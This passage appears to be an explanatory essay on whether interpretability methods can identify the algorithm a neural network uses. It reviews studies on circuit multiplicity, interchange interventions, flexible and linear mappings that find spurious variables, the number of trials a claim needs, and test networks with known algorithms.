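The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and searched for neurons where interchange interventions had the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches,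 including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the search by algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit.

A simple network shows how one neuron can get two labels. It has three hidden neurons, *u* = *a* + *b*, *v* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and *w* = ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), and it outputs 1 if *u* − 2*v* − 2*w* is positive.

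| Inputs | *u* | *v* | *w* | *u* − 2*v* − 2*w* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron *v* is active only if both inputs are 1, and *w* only if neither is. A researcher could separate *u*'s value of 0 from the higher values and label *u* "at least one input is 1", or separate 2 from the lower values and label it "both inputs are 1". Either way, the three neurons' labels together determine the right answer on every input.

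An interchange intervention can reject one of them. If the researcher copies *u* = 2 from a run with two 1s into a run with one, the total becomes 2 and the answer stays 1. This fits "at least one", whose value hasn't changed. Under "both", the answer should have become 0. Méloux and colleagues checked that their 45,543 labelings were consistent with the network's activations but did not test them with interchange interventions, so that number is weak evidence of how many algorithms would pass a causal test. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they did pass one.

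Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference matters for finding where a computation happens, but less for telling which algorithm the network uses. The important result for telling which algorithm it uses is that both of the algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly.

It is also unusually easy to find many explanations for a network that computes XOR, because XOR has only four inputs. When networks of a fixed size were trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right output.

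### Different neurons, same effect

Something similar happens in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "France", to the final one, "Paris". Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

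Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was fairly low, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs a separate test.

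These subsets are weak evidence that the model uses two algorithms. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect could change a close decision. A researcher who had found only one subset could be right about what the model computes but still be wrong to call those neurons *the* circuit for it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the different circuits its analyses produced were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing before treating them as equivalent.

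### When the mapping does the computing

Distributed alignment search usually uses only rotations to map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

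Suppose a network adds 7 + 5 + 4 in a single step, without first computing 7 + 5. Its activations are different for every set of three numbers, so a flexible enough mapping can recover the numbers from them, add 7 and 5, and label the result, 12, "first sum". If the researcher replaces this 12 with 5, the first sum for 2 + 3 + 1, the mapping can convert the change into activations that make the network output 5 + 4 = 9. The network then passes the test for an algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers, even though the mapping did that addition.

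Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using the "Mary and John" task that revealed GPT-2's backup heads. The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. A flexible mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer mapping gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

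*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to earlier arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects would count as running almost any program if the mapping between object and program were loose enough. Other philosophers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causes and effects. That reply works less well against the new theorem, because its mappings already satisfy a causal test.

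### Restricting the mapping

Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, blocks the theorem about unrestricted mappings. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear mapping can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

Suppose a network's activations have a coordinate *d* that is 1 if a sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't. Changing *d* has no effect on the answer. Another coordinate, *s*, is 0 for all ordinary sums, but lowering it by 1 would lower the answer by ten. The base input is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source input is 18 + 11, which doesn't.

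| What the researcher copies from the source | *d* | *s* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| *d* | −1 | 0 | 91 |
| *s* | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| The value along the diagonal between *d* and *s* | 0 | −1 | 81 |

Copying along the diagonal gives 81, the same result as switching off a carry variable would give, even though the network has no such variable. The intervention uses a difference in *d* to change *s*, which the network itself never does.

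Sutter and colleagues found a case like this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A rotation could not isolate a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could, and interventions on that variable changed the tens digit as predicted. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions containing it, the model was still right 98.8% of the time. They could also use the same information about carries to change answers by amounts other than ten, which should not be possible with a real carry variable. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, but the two results together make it unlikely that the model uses this variable to add.

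The same work suggests checking whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs is also the one that changes the output, as it should be if the variable is genuine. For the carry, the two directions were at right angles. For subject-verb agreement in number, which the tested models do compute, a single direction could do both.

### New inputs and simpler explanations

Another remedy is to test the match on inputs that the researcher didn't use to find the mapping. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on sentences with another set. A mapping that captured the order of the names should have worked for any names.

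Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply to the theorem on this idea. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some mapping passes the causal test. But they hold that the algorithm explains the network's behavior only if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two judgments agree. If she does this by comparing the two relations, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, but a mapping that works only for faces gives no reason to expect that.

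The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way from those used to fit the mapping. The mapping for the carry in Llama worked on held-out sums, and the flexible mappings worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. So testing on ordinary held-out data can fail to reveal the problem, just as it can fail to reveal a network's shortcuts.

Researchers might also prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Geiger and colleagues argue that a simple algorithm may predict new behavior better, because people and networks both tend to learn solutions that compress their experience. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether researchers should reject an explanation because it needs one more neuron. Preferring the simplest explanation can also lead researchers to the wrong algorithm. If a network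 tracks parity with a cycle of four states, the two-state procedure is simpler and gives the same answers.

The complexity of the mapping should also count. A two-line algorithm is not a simple explanation if it takes an eight-layer network to connect it to the activations. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler mappings worked increasingly well as models trained, which is useful evidence, but they know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complex mapping.

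### Descriptions that can both be true

Some explanations differ without conflicting. The clock and pizza algorithms may be versions of one abstract procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more detail than a rough way to steer it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

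This reply covers only part of the problem. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, as the two labels for *u* did, a researcher can carry out the intervention and reject at least one of them. If they agree about every possible intervention at the chosen level of detail, there is little left to disagree about. The difficult cases are in between, where each explanation has its own mapping and therefore its own interventions. Both explanations can pass their own tests, and a higher score for one doesn't refute the other. Independent evidence from errors, probes or new kinds of input is most useful in these cases.

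### How many experiments a claim needs

Even a precise claim about internals needs enough experiments to support it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many. They consider claims such as "copying these activations has the predicted effect more than 90% of the time". For a network θ that satisfies the claim, the hardest rival to exclude is the network θ′ that violates it but would produce the most similar results. The *information distance* to that rival is

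*D*\* = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′)).

*a* is a type of experiment, *w*ₐ is the share of trials given to it, and *P*ₐ is the probability distribution of its results. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial provides on average for θ over θ′. The maximum over *w* means the researcher divides the trials among experiments in the best way.

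If *D*\* is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, any method that is certain to establish it eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials, where α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. The table shows this minimum for the claim above, with α = 5%.

| True success rate | *D*\* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
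| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

He and colleagues also built two systems for which the argument about behavior holds exactly. In one, each of four noisy units reads the other three, and in the other, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before it. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, any given result has the same probability in both systems. *D*\* is therefore 0 for any claim about how they differ inside, however often the experimenter repeats the test. But recording a single unit in between gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives those odds after about four trials.

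They then studied 30 recurrent networks that tracked parity with 100% accuracy. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the parity. A set counted if replacing its units' activations made the output follow the source more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Before testing seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues wrote down claims such as "at most three attention heads are enough for this task." They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. Estimating a success rate from a fixed batch of prompts, as researchers often do, was much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted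 it 38% of the time with 100 prompts.

The size of a circuit does not identify the algorithm. All 30 recurrent networks might switch between "even" and "odd" and differ only in how many units store the current state. Two networks with circuits of the same size might use different algorithms, one with a cycle of two states and the other with a cycle of four. Identifying the algorithm requires claims about what the units represent and how the network updates their values.

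Researchers could test such claims in the same way. For sums of three numbers, they might claim that after an intervention the network gives the answer predicted by "add *a* and *b* first" on more than 90% of the pairs where every other candidate predicts something else. Certifying this claim would count strongly against the listed rivals, but not against an unlisted algorithm that makes the same predictions. It also wouldn't rule out a spurious variable like the carry in Llama. Copying along the direction for such a variable can still usually change the answer as predicted, and more trials would only confirm that it does.

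### Testing the methods on known algorithms

Researchers can test these methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, as Moshagen and Hilbig tested theirs on simulated people. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, then moving the number to the matching position. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know which steps the transformer carries out.

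Compiled networks are unusually tidy, so a method might succeed on them and fail on trained ones. For the InterpBench collection (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues instead used interchange interventions to train transformers to follow known algorithms. The training also penalized any effect on the answer from parts of the network outside the algorithm. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks. By contrast, nobody knew which algorithm Llama used. The carry was a plausible variable proposed in a benchmark, so a high score there could not confirm that the method had found the truth.

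A good set of test networks would include some that should fool a weak method. For two candidate algorithms, A and B, it might look like this:

| Test network | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|
| Uses A | A |
| Uses B | B |
| Uses an algorithm that is not on the list | Neither |
| Uses B, but also holds A's intermediate values without using them | B |
| Has random weights | Neither |

Researchers could use the results to judge how much to trust a conclusion about a new network. Suppose a method chooses A for 95% of the networks that use A and for 20% of those that don't. A verdict of "A" then favors A by less than 5 to 1 (0.95 to 0.20), even if the new network matches A perfectly. If most of the wrong verdicts came from networks that hold A's values without using them, researchers would also know which intervention to try next. These rates apply to ordinary networks only as far as the test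 networks resemble them, so researchers should build test networks with the same architecture, task and amount of training as the network they want to explain.
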